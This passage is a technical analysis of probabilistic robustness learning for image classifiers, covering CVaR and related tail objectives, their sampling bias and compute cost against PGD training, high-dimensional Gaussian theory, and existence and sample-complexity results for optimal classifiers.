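Robey and colleagues tried M = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, found that more samples gave more robustness, and used 20 throughout. They tried the same five values for T and saw no significant improvement beyond ten steps. For ρ they tried 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

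The last three values are odd because ρ should be a share. When ρ is above 1, lowering α always lowers the CVaR objective, so the objective has no minimum. In the algorithm, α falls at every step, whatever the losses are. Once α is below all the losses, every perturbation counts equally, and the update is noise augmentation with 20 draws per image and the gradient divided by ρ. Setting ρ to exactly 1 also gives the plain mean.

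So if the steps on α run to completion, only ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 train on a tail of more than one perturbation (the worst two and the worst ten of the 20, respectively). The two smaller values give the worst of 20, and the four larger ones give an average. Robey and colleagues remark that, perhaps surprisingly, larger values of ρ tended to produce higher quantile accuracy, and suggest that unstable training at small ρ may be the reason. They do not report the ρ or the T they selected, so their best networks could have come from training on something close to an average over 20 random perturbations, a much less novel method than the one in the theory.

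### Bias and variance

PRL draws new perturbations at each step on α, which complicates the reduction to worst-of-M. Averaged over new draws, the slope g_α equals the slope of the true objective for any M, so with enough small steps α would approach the true quantile loss instead of the largest loss in one sample. But twenty steps with M = 20 use 400 draws, about four of them from the worst one per cent, so the estimate would still be rough.

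If α equalled the true quantile loss, the weight update would be correct on average but very noisy. With ρ = 0.01 and M = 20, 82% of images would have no draw in the tail and therefore no gradient, and each tail perturbation of the others would get a weight of 5. In a minibatch of 128 images, about 23 would affect the update. Minimising fully over α on each sample avoids this noise but gives an estimate that is too low.

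It is easy to see why the sample CVaR is too low on average. For any fixed α, the sampled objective has the right expected value. Choosing the best α for that particular sample can only reduce it. Levy and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and B, the shortfall is at most of order

$$B\,\min\{1,\ (\rho M)^{-1/2}\}$$

With ρM = 0.2 this bound is no better than B, so it guarantees nothing. At ρ = 0.01, reducing the square-root factor to 0.1 would take 10,000 perturbations per image. The bound covers the worst loss distributions, and the error can be far smaller, as in the last row of the table. Because the bound depends only on the distribution of the losses, it holds for perturbations as well as for training examples.

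They also show that the variance of the gradient estimate falls in proportion to 1/M. In their experiments with linear models on digits and on ImageNet, a large image collection, the bias was negligible with batches as small as ten. This result is encouraging, but the tails were taken over training examples, so it is weak evidence about an image whose failures make up 0.5% of the box.

Multilevel Monte Carlo can remove most of the bias with less computation. It usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one, and scales up the correction from the large batch to make up for its rarity. The average number of draws needed to match the accuracy of a given batch size grows only with the logarithm of that size. Levy and colleagues found that the extra variance made it perform worse in practice than plain minibatches with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate.

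Their theory also shows that, for convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations minibatch CVaR needs for a given accuracy grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is the tail share. The guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on the threshold and the weights together grows as 1/ρ². At ρ = 0.01 these rates differ by a factor of 100. They prove that 1/ρ is the best possible rate in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, so a better estimator can't avoid this growth in general.

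In deep networks, the variance can be a bigger problem than the bias. In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Levy and colleagues took the tail over training examples and trained on the same thresholded loss as PRL. Only a fraction ρ of each batch had a gradient, and the factor 1/ρ magnified it. The computation usually overflowed at ordinary learning rates, so they had to use much smaller ones. In one comparison, training on the mean loss reached 85% training accuracy in 9 epochs, while training on the thresholded loss never passed 70%.

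It sometimes achieved a low CVaR by learning to give every class nearly the same probability. With ten classes, such a network has a loss of about 2.3 on every example, so it has no tail of much higher losses, but it is useless as a classifier. PRL should be less prone to this because it averages over images, and equal probabilities would raise the loss on all the easy ones.

Curi and colleagues addressed this by changing which examples the network is trained on. Their sampler first chooses examples uniformly, then raises an example's probability after a high loss, without exceeding CVaR's cap. The network takes an ordinary gradient step on the sampled examples, so there is no factor of 1/ρ. This method reached 85% in 7 epochs, while a smoothed version of the thresholded loss needed 21.

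The same sampler seems hard to apply to perturbations. A training example comes back every epoch, so the sampler can learn that it is difficult, but the same point in a 3,072-dimensional box is almost never drawn twice. The sampler would have to learn which regions of the box are harmful. Zhang and colleagues do something like this in *PRASS* when they adjust a Gaussian perturbation distribution before estimating EVaR.

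### Estimating the other objectives

The tilted loss needs no threshold. With M sampled losses, its exponential weights become a softmax:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{t\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{t\ell_j}}$$

For the ten losses above, the worst perturbation gets 35% of the weight at t = 1 and 98% at t = 5.

Robey and colleagues report that this gradient becomes unstable for large t in deep networks. Part of the instability can come from numerical overflow. At t = 50, the largest value they tried, a loss of 2.2 requires computing e¹¹⁰, which is too large for the usual 32-bit floating-point numbers. Subtracting the largest loss from every loss before exponentiating prevents the overflow without changing the weights. But nearly all the weight still falls on one perturbation, and the next draw may produce a very different one.

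The sampled tilted loss is never above the largest sampled loss and at most ln(M)/t below it. With M = 20 and t = 50 the gap is at most 0.06, so here too the method is almost worst-of-20 training. Like the sample CVaR, the estimate is too low on average, in this case because the logarithm is concave. Piat, Fadili and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization*, arrive at a similar calculation from adversarial training by replacing the inner maximum with an entropy-penalized version, which they estimate by random sampling.

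Plain sampling has the same limit for the L^q norm. With 20 draws and q = 100, the estimated norm is always within 3% of the largest sampled loss. Rice and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a perturbation as a moving particle. It gives the particle a random push, uses the gradient of the loss to bend its path, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. In the long run, the particle visits each perturbation in proportion to its probability under r times L^q, so it spends most of its time where losses are high. This finds rarer perturbations than independent draws do, but every move needs a gradient with respect to the image, as a PGD step does. Robey and colleagues consider the norm too hard to evaluate efficiently during training.

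Max-of-m augmentation, the idea behind MaxUp, trains on the worst of m sampled perturbations, where the user chooses m. Its objective is the expected worst loss among m draws, so m draws estimate it without bias. CVaR with ρ = 0.01 and M = 20 also uses only the worst of 20 draws, although its stated target is the worst one per cent of perturbations.

### Counting forward and backward passes

Robey and colleagues say that PRL takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient with roughly twice the computation. The last column of the table therefore counts each backward pass as two forward passes and gives the total for updating on one image.

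| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, one draw | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One-step adversarial training | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Worst of 20 draws | 21 | 1 | 23 |
| Ten-step PGD training | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| PRL, M = 20, T = 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| PRL, M = 20, T = 10 | 200 | 20 | 240 |
| CVaR by sorting, M = 300, ρ = 0.01 | 303 | 3 | 309 |

Robey and colleagues used ten-step PGD for training on CIFAR-10. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, and an eleventh pair of passes updates the weights. The rows for the worst of 20 and for sorting assume that the program computes all the losses, then repeats the forward pass for the perturbations it keeps. The figure for PGD is probably too high, because its search steps need gradients only for the pixels, not for the weights.

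By this count, PRL with 20 samples and ten threshold steps takes about seven times as much computation as adversarial training, though it is meant to take less. Skipping the backward pass for losses below α would help a little, but the 200 forward passes would remain. Even with T = 1, PRL takes less computation than ten-step PGD only if it skips most of those backward passes.

PRL may compare more favourably on elapsed time. The random perturbations don't depend on one another or on α, so a processor with spare capacity can evaluate them all at once, while PGD steps must run in sequence. On a processor already fully loaded, total arithmetic matters more. In the CIFAR-10 timings in *PRBench*, however, CVaR training took about twice as long per epoch as PGD training (61 seconds against 30).

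Sampling can take less computation than ten-step PGD if the program draws perturbations once, sorts the losses and runs the backward pass only for the worst. If it keeps one perturbation, the break-even point is M = 30 draws. But 30 draws miss the worst 1% of perturbations 74% of the time, and the 300 needed to reach it reliably take more than nine times as much computation as the PGD search. Compared with one-step adversarial training, the break-even point is three draws.

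## Theory of the accuracy trade-off in high dimensions

Robey and colleagues support PRL partly with a proof in a model simple enough that the best classifiers have exact formulas.

### Two Gaussian classes

In the model of Robey and colleagues, an input is a point in d dimensions with the label +1 or −1. The two classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction, and a share π of the inputs has the label +1. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius ε instead of a box, so ε limits the perturbation's total length.

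A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. For a correctly classified input at distance s from the boundary, the perturbations that cause an error form a spherical cap, the part of the ball of radius ε around the input that lies beyond the boundary. Let v_ρ be the distance at which this cap holds a share ρ of the ball's volume. The local error probability exceeds ρ exactly when s is less than v_ρ, while an attacker succeeds whenever s is less than ε.

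The quantile error is one minus ProbAcc(ρ), and it counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong when clean. By the argument above, it equals the clean error after moving the two class centres towards each other by v_ρ. The worst-case error equals the clean error after moving them by ε. All three problems therefore have the same solution with a different shift v:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(x^\top\mu\,\Big(1-\frac{v}{\|\mu\|}\Big)-\frac{q}{2}\Big),\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

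Setting v = 0 minimises the clean error. Robey and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that setting v = v_ρ minimises the quantile error among linear classifiers, for ρ up to one half and ε below ‖μ‖. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives the worst-case solution, v = ε.

For a fixed ρ above zero and large d,

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

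where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gap between the lowest quantile error and the Bayes error, the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. At ρ = 0 the shift is ε in every dimension, and the gap doesn't shrink.

Suppose the classes are equally common, ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01. Then v_ρ is 2.33/55.4, or about 0.042, and the lowest errors are:

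- clean: Φ(−2), or 2.3%
- quantile: Φ(−1.958), or 2.5%
- worst case: Φ(−1), or 15.9%

The quantile error would be 3.8% in 100 dimensions and 2.31% in 150,528, a common input size for ImageNet, compared with a clean error of 2.28%. The worst-case error is 15.9% in both cases.

The proposition covers only linear classifiers, but nonlinear ones could improve on the 2.5% by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Any classifier can be converted into one that predicts, at each x, the original's majority vote over the perturbations of x. This vote is correct wherever the original is correct on 99% of perturbations, so its clean error is at most the original's quantile error. Since no classifier has a clean error below 2.28%, none can have a quantile error below 2.28% either.

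### When the best classifiers differ

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the formula reduces to sign(xᵀμ) for every v. The same classifier is therefore optimal for clean inputs, for the quantile error and against an attacker. Dobriban and colleagues note this for the clean and worst cases. The three error rates in the example all belong to this classifier and differ only in what counts as a failure.

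In this case, adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy, so the 15.9% is not a loss that it causes. PRL also does no better than ordinary training. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common too, but adversarial training lowers clean accuracy there by about ten points. The balanced model therefore does not reproduce the drop that PRL is meant to avoid.

Unequal classes do produce a trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate it with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a rare class that makes up 20% of the inputs. The table applies the formulas to their example, with d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01 for the quantile error.

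| Classifier that minimises | Clean error | Quantile error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 11.2% | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Quantile error | 11.2% | 11.5% | 20.7% |
| Worst-case error | 13.7% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

The worst-case solution pushes the boundary past the centre of the rare class and misclassifies 65% of that class on clean inputs, compared with 38% for the first classifier. Robey and colleagues object to this kind of sacrifice, and PRL avoids it, with a clean error only about 0.002 percentage points above the minimum. But PRL's quantile error is also only about 0.002 percentage points below the first classifier's, because the ordinary optimum already has nearly the best quantile error.

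A third class can create a trade-off even when the classes are almost equally common. Dobriban and colleagues describe three Gaussian classes in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. In their example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class is more robust than the Bayes classifier, but it misclassifies every clean input from that class.

Robey and colleagues also prove a matching result for linear regression with squared loss, where the target is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs plus noise. The gap again shrinks as 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, the noise has variance 1, and ε, d and ρ are as in the first example. The true weights then give an average loss of 1 on clean inputs, about 1.07 at the 99th percentile of perturbations, and 3.6 under worst-case perturbations. The best linear predictor under worst-case perturbations always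 predicts zero, so its loss is 2 on both clean and perturbed inputs. Worst-case training would therefore double the clean loss, which makes a much clearer case for PRL than balanced classification does.

### Why random perturbations barely move a linear score

In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/√3,072, or 0.018, along any direction chosen in advance. For a linear classifier, this means that the perturbation is almost parallel to the decision boundary, and the parallel part does not change the score. Only one random perturbation in a hundred moves the input more than 0.042 towards the boundary. An attacker can move it by 1, about 24 times as far, by pointing the whole perturbation in that direction.

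The small size of v_ρ therefore explains both why PRL loses little accuracy and why it does not protect against an attacker. An input counts as a success if it is at least v_ρ from the boundary, so an attacker who can move inputs 24 times that far can still flip most of those that only just pass.

Earlier work established the √d ratio without reference to tail training. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions in which a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. The example's criterion was a 1% chance of changing the label, much like PRL's tolerance at ρ = 0.01.

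For a box, the ratio depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that it grows with ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. With equal weights, as in the earlier linear example, this quotient takes its largest value, √d. The attacker's shift of 96 standard deviations is then about 41 times the 99th-percentile shift. With a weight vector in a random direction, the ratio is about 33.

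If the class depends on a single pixel, the ratio is only 1.02, because one uniform random number comes within 2% of its maximum once in a hundred draws. Tail training would then protect against nearly the whole box. The same is true if the weights are equal and one random number brightens or darkens all the pixels together. The ratio depends on how many independent directions the noise has and how many of them the classifier uses.

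An attacker needs very few of those directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions. For a linear classifier, the shortest successful perturbation in that subspace is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With m = 6 and d = 3,072, the attacker can typically move an input 0.044 of the radius towards the boundary, which is further than 99% of random perturbations move it.

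### How small ρ would have to be

To protect an input against an attacker with half the permitted radius, PRL would need v_ρ = ε/2. The cap beyond that distance fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − 1/4) ε, or 0.866ε. Volume scales with the d-th power of the radius, so the cap's share of the volume is at most

$$0.866^{3072}\approx 10^{-192}$$

The exact share is even smaller, around 10⁻¹⁹⁴. The next table gives the tail share for other distances, again for a linear classifier with 3,072 dimensions.

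| Protected distance, as a share of the radius | Required ρ |
|---|---|
| 4.2% | 0.01 |
| 10% | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% | about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 50% | about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |

Sampling can't reach the lower rows. A PRL run of 115 epochs with 200 draws per image per epoch gives each image 23,000 perturbations. The most extreme of them would typically cover about 7% of the distance an attacker covers. Pooling the draws for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, more than a billion in total, raises this only to 11%.

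In 10 dimensions, ρ = 0.04 is enough to protect half the radius, but in 100 dimensions ρ must be about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Tail training could therefore offer meaningful protection against an attacker who controls only a few quantities, such as the angle and brightness of a photograph.

Robey and colleagues describe a phase transition at ρ = 0, because the gap vanishes in high dimensions for every positive ρ but not for zero. This is correct when ρ stays fixed as d grows without limit. But at any finite d, the protected distance rises smoothly from 4% of the radius to all of it as ρ falls from 0.01 to 0. The transition appears because the values of ρ that would give substantial protection shrink exponentially with d. Their normal approximation for v_ρ also holds only for fixed ρ. At half the radius, it gives a tail share of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which is 25 orders of magnitude too large.

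### Curved decision boundaries

A deep network's boundary is curved, and even a slight curve can matter because random perturbations move an input so far sideways. If ε = 1 and the boundary near an input is part of a sphere of radius 12, the boundary bends by 1/24, or 0.042, at a sideways distance of 1. This is as much as the 99th-percentile shift. If the boundary curves around the input, an input that fails on 1% of perturbations is about 0.084 from the nearest error, twice the distance for a flat boundary. If the boundary curves away from the input, the input can have the same failure rate and be right next to an error.

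For error regions with more extreme shapes, ρ does not determine the distance from the input to the nearest error. Suppose a network is correct everywhere within a distance R of an input and wrong everywhere beyond it. In 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a failure rate of 1% requires R to be 99.9997% of the radius, and an attacker could succeed only in the thin shell beyond R. At the other extreme, a thin spike of errors can reach almost to the input and take up hardly any volume. Passing the quantile test at ρ = 0.01 therefore guarantees that a linear classifier is correct within 4% of the radius, but it guarantees no distance for a general classifier.

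Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) rule still holds if the decision boundary's curvature is small enough. Their condition is strict for a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, where the radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. They could not measure the full curvature of a network, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, which looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met.

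The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each and restricted the search to subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. In every case, the required perturbation was on average within 10% of the flat-boundary prediction. Franceschi and colleagues tested random noise on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-19, an older image classifier, and the flat-boundary estimate was again accurate. They also found that most images kept their label when pixel values were rounded to three bits. Rounding errors behave much like uniform noise, so in this case a user needs protection against random changes.

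Individual images can deviate from the average. Ford and colleagues used the error rate under Gaussian noise to predict the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. For one image the prediction was 0.081, and PGD found an error at 0.159. For another it was 0.246, and PGD found an error at 0.189. The first gap may be partly due to PGD failing to find the nearest error, but the second can't be, because the error PGD found was closer than predicted.

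These networks had ordinary training rather than PRL. PRL's CIFAR-10 network has near-zero accuracy under PGD, which suggests that PRL doesn't teach a network to curve its boundary around each image, though in principle it might.

The benefit of curvature is also limited. In the two-Gaussian model, Dobriban and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is the best possible against an attacker, so no curved boundary can lower the 15.9%. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) find a similar limit for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere. For any model with a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error has an upper bound, which is reached only when the errors form a spherical cap. Three networks they trained came close to this bound.

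Ford and colleagues apply the same geometry to Gaussian noise around one image. If noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors with probability p below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − p). For p = 0.01 this is 2.33σ, although the noise typically has length about 55σ. The bound holds for a decision boundary of any shape, and a flat boundary attains it. But it covers only the noisy copies, so it doesn't rule out a boundary that encloses the clean image.

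### A fixed radius and a fixed signal

The 1/√d rate also depends on keeping the Euclidean radius ε and the distance between the classes fixed as the dimension grows. Image experiments usually fix the change per pixel instead. For a weight vector of length 1, the 99th-percentile shift from uniform noise in a box of half-width 8/255 is about 0.042 in any high dimension, as long as the weight isn't concentrated on a few pixels. With equal weights, the largest shift an attacker can cause grows with the number of pixels, from 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image to 12 for an ImageNet input.

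In that setting, the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness stays constant as pixels are added, unless they also move the classes further apart. They may well, since a larger photograph holds more information, but then the clean error falls too. The ratio of the attacker's shift to the random shift grows as √d under either convention, which makes it the more reliable of the two results.

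## Whether optimal classifiers exist and can be learned from finite data

The two-Gaussian model has an explicit formula for the best linear classifier. For most other data, nobody can write down PRL's best classifier, and it isn't obvious that one exists. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) studied the question in *It Begins with a Boundary*, mainly for two classes and the 0–1 loss. They found that a classifier can be optimal for PRL and still misclassify the unaltered images.

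### Wrong on the image, right around it

PRL's objective depends only on random perturbations. Suppose a classifier is wrong on an image and on a thin spike around it that fills 0.5% of the box, but right everywhere else in the box. With ρ = 0.01, the image has zero loss. A classifier could even be wrong at every training image and right at all the points around them. Its PRL loss would be zero because isolated points have no volume, but its clean accuracy on the training set would be 0%.

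The quantile accuracy of Robey and colleagues has the same flaw, since it counts such an image as a success. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies when clean, and this flaw is a better reason for doing so than the one they gave.

Bungert and colleagues repair the objective by taking the larger of the clean loss and the quantile loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{\ell(f_\theta(x),y),\;Q_\rho(L)\big\}\Big]$$

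For training, they replace the quantile loss with CVaR. The table shows the 0–1 version of each objective for four kinds of image, with ρ = 0.01.

| Prediction on the clean image | p | PRL | Modified PRL | CVaR | Modified CVaR | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| right | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

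CVaR alone reduces the problem but does not remove it. The third image still has only half the loss of the fourth, and if the classifier were wrong only at the image itself, CVaR would also be zero.

The change to the algorithm is small. For each image, the program estimates CVaR from the random draws and uses the gradient of either that estimate or the loss on the clean image, whichever is larger. With a smooth network, the clean loss should rarely exceed the true CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst one per cent of the image's perturbations, so most updates would be the same as before.

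The experiments fit this expectation. Bungert and colleagues trained both versions on CIFAR-10, with 20 draws per image. At ρ = 0.01 the modified version had a clean accuracy of 80.7%, against 81.7% for the original, and at ρ = 0.5 it had 91.5%, against 90.7%. They then drew 100 perturbations of every image that each network misclassified. For the vast majority of these images, the network also misclassified all 100 perturbations, but for a few it classified nearly all of them correctly. They found no strong evidence that the modified version produced fewer images of this second kind.

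They blame the rough estimate of CVaR from samples. A larger difficulty is that the theory excludes very few of these images.

With ρ = 0.01, an image with p = 0.3 has a modified loss of 1 whether the clean prediction is right or wrong, so correcting that prediction alone does not lower the objective. The formal guarantee covers only the limit as ρ goes to 0. In that limit, an optimal classifier that gets an image wrong also gets a positive share of the perturbations wrong, but that share could be tiny.

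### Clean error plus a boundary term

Under the 0–1 loss, the modified objective splits into two parts:

$$\text{clean error}\;+\;\mathbb{P}\big[\text{clean prediction right and }p(x)>\rho\big]$$

The adversarial objective splits in the same way, except that its second part counts every correctly classified image that an attacker can cause to be misclassified. The original PRL objective equals the modified one minus the share of images that are misclassified when clean and have p ≤ ρ, and this subtraction is the flaw described above.

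Bungert and colleagues interpret the second part as a kind of boundary length, because only images near the decision boundary contribute to it. They show that for a smooth boundary and a small perturbation radius ε, it is approximately the boundary's area, weighted by how much data lies there, multiplied by ε and a constant. The constant is 1 for adversarial training.

For uniform noise in a ball, their formula gives PRL a constant of v_ρ/ε, the share of the radius that PRL protects under a linear classifier. With 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, the constant is 0.042, and replacing the step with CVaR raises it to 0.048. In this limit, modified PRL therefore penalises the boundary about as much as adversarial training with a radius one twenty-fourth the size, so adversarial training with a much smaller radius is a natural comparison. The result holds for a fixed smooth boundary, and they leave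 open whether the best classifiers converge.

### Why a concave penalty helps

A sensible objective may have no optimal classifier, because increasingly intricate boundaries can keep lowering the loss without reaching a minimum. To prove that an optimal classifier exists, one usually takes a sequence of improving classifiers and shows that its limit is optimal.

Bungert and colleagues give an example where this argument fails for the step at ρ. Two images with different labels have overlapping balls, and ρ is 0.9 times the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. Each image then has zero loss as long as no more than 90% of the overlap is given the other image's label. Any roughly even split of the overlap gives both images zero loss, including a split into very fine stripes. As the stripes become finer, they approach a uniform output of 0.5 throughout the overlap. Rounding this output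 to a single label gives the whole overlap to one image, so the other image's loss is no longer zero.

Under CVaR's function min(p/ρ, 1), splitting the overlap between the images no longer lowers the total loss. With ρ = 0.9, an even split gives each image a loss of 0.5/0.9, or 1.11 in total, while assigning the whole overlap to one image gives a total of 1. Because the function is concave, no split here has a lower total loss than the better of the two extremes.

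The existence results depend on whether the classifier is hard, which means it outputs exactly 0 or 1, or soft, which means it can output any value in between. They apply to both the original and the modified objective.

| Penalty on p | Hard classifiers | Soft classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Step at ρ | existence not proved | an optimum exists |
| CVaR's min(p/ρ, 1) | an optimum exists | an optimum exists |

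For hard classifiers, the theorem allows any non-decreasing concave penalty and a very large class of classifiers. Its proof finds an optimal soft classifier and shows that rounding it at almost any threshold gives an optimal hard one. The results for soft classifiers also cover neural networks with continuous activations and bounded weights. If the weights are unbounded, a network can approach a step function as they grow but never reach it. None of these theorems shows that gradient descent finds the optimum.

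The same analysis shows that, under mild conditions on the noise, the lowest achievable CVaR loss approaches the lowest adversarial loss as ρ goes to 0, but the classifiers that achieve these minimums may differ. PRL therefore does not fully span the range from ordinary to adversarial training. In one example with three data points, a classifier is optimal in the PRL limit with a loss of 1/5, the same as the adversarial minimum. Its own adversarial loss is 3/5, because it has an isolated error at one data point that an attacker can reach by perturbing another.

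As ρ in min(p/ρ, 1) grows without limit, the modified objective becomes the clean error. The original objective instead goes to zero for every classifier, and no value of ρ turns it into the clean error.

### A class where tolerance saves samples

An optimal classifier is of little use if learning it takes an unrealistic number of training images. Learning theorists measure this difficulty partly by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A proper learner must return a classifier from the same class whose best member it is compared with. For the ordinary 0–1 loss, a proper learner that minimises the training error is guaranteed to succeed if the VC dimension is finite.

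Robey and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that tolerating rare errors can reduce the number of samples needed. For any ρ₀ below one half, they construct a class of classifiers around m = ⌈log₂(1/ρ₀)⌉ + 1 images whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For ρ₀ = 0.01, m is 8.

The class has one classifier for each of the 256 strings of eight zeros and ones. All eight images have the label 1, and each classifier predicts 1 except in some tiny regions. A classifier has such a region near an image only if its string has a 1 in that image's position. At ρ = 0 any region counts as a failure, so the class can produce all 256 patterns of success and failure. The number of samples needed to estimate the lowest achievable loss then grows in proportion to log(1/ρ₀). For ρ between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, a constant number of samples is enough.

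The sample complexity falls because the problem becomes trivial. Once ρ reaches ρ₀, the regions are too small to affect the loss, so all 256 classifiers have the same loss on every image. Robey and colleagues call the reduction exponential, but the VC dimension at ρ = 0 is only 8 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 for ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. They also say in their introduction that PRL has the same sample complexity as ordinary training, which is a much broader claim than the proposition supports.

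### A class where tolerance does not help

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that the broader claim is false. For every ρ below 1, they construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under PRL's 0–1 loss.

The construction adds one more region near each image, with a share of exactly ρ, on which every classifier is wrong. This uses up the whole tolerance, so an image with no other error region has p = ρ and passes, while one with even a tiny additional error region fails. The class can again produce every pattern of success and failure, although no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels.

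For any number of training samples m, there are such a class and a data distribution for which some classifier in the class has zero loss, but any proper learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a classifier with a loss above 1/8. The perturbations are uniform noise in an ordinary ball, so only the class of classifiers is unusual.

The restriction to proper learners matters because a classifier that always predicts 1, which is outside the class, would never fail on the images in this construction.

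### Losses that finite data can handle

The step at ρ causes the difficulty, because an arbitrarily small change in p can change the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is enough if the loss is a Lipschitz function of p, meaning that its slope has a limit. Minimising the training loss then works, and the sufficient number of samples grows roughly as

$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}\times(\text{steepest slope})^2}{(\text{permitted excess loss})^2}$$

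One of their examples is CVaR's min(p/ρ, 1). The theorem also separates the other objectives. The last column leaves out a logarithmic factor.

| Objective under the 0–1 loss | Steepest slope in p | Sample bound relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Worst of 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Tilted loss, t = 5 | 29 | 870 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| EVaR, L^q norm with q = 10, quantile loss | no limit | theorem does not apply |

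EVaR, the objective in *PRASS*, is continuous in p but rises steeply near zero. At ρ = 0.01, it reaches 0.1 when p is about 4 × 10⁻²². A Lipschitz approximation would have a slope of around 10²⁰, making the sample bound useless. A meaningful bound for EVaR training therefore requires assumptions beyond a finite VC dimension, such as limits on how the loss varies within the box.

Finite VC dimension isn't always necessary for learning either. Raman and colleagues give a class with infinite VC dimension that is still learnable under these losses, because averaging over perturbations can smooth out the classifiers' complexity.

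### Competing with a more robust classifier

Learning under the step loss becomes possible again if the learner is compared with a weaker benchmark. Raman and colleagues train the learner at a stricter tolerance ρ* and test it at ρ. They guarantee that its loss at ρ is at most slightly above the lowest loss that any classifier in the class achieves at ρ*. The proof uses a ramp loss that lies between the two step losses, and the ramp's slope of 1/(ρ − ρ*) determines the number of samples needed.

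This guarantee is trivial in their own counterexample, because every classifier there fails on at least a share ρ of the perturbations of every image. At any stricter tolerance, all of them therefore have a loss of 1, which any learner can match.

A related theorem shows that if adversarial training exactly minimises the worst-case 0–1 loss on enough training data, the resulting classifier's quantile error is at most slightly above the lowest worst-case error in the class. This guarantee holds for every noise distribution on the perturbation set, whereas PRL requires knowing the distribution in advance. But the bound can be loose, because the lowest worst-case error can be much higher than the lowest quantile error, which PRL aims for. In the balanced Gaussian example, the two are 15.9% and 2.5%.

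### Applying the results to neural networks

Proposition 4.2 shows that a saving is possible for some class, but gives no reason to expect one for a neural network. The counterexample rules out any general theorem that relies on finite VC dimension alone, but it doesn't show that PRL fails on networks, whose errors needn't fill the tolerance so precisely.

The upper bounds apply to two-class networks with finite VC dimension, but they require far too many samples. With ρ = 0.01, ρ* = 0.005 and a permitted excess loss of 0.1, the sample bound is about four million times the VC dimension, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The bounds also assume exact values of p and an exact minimum of the training loss, while PRL estimates the tail from 20 draws.

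A stability argument can bound the gap between training and test loss without using the VC dimension. The gap is small if replacing one training image would change the trained network only slightly. If the gradient at every perturbation has length at most G, the CVaR gradient does too, because it is a weighted average of those gradients. But the same limit holds for the mean and, where its gradient exists, for the maximum, so it isn't an advantage of CVaR over either.

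The usual stability argument for gradient descent also requires the gradient to change smoothly with the weights. Sampled CVaR violates this condition whenever two losses swap places at the edge of the tail. With 20 draws and ρ = 0.5, a swap moves a tenth of the weight from one perturbation to another. With ρ = 0.01, it moves all of it, as in worst-of-20 training. A stability bound for exact CVaR therefore doesn't automatically cover the sampled version that people run. Gaps measured in experiments are better evidence about networks.

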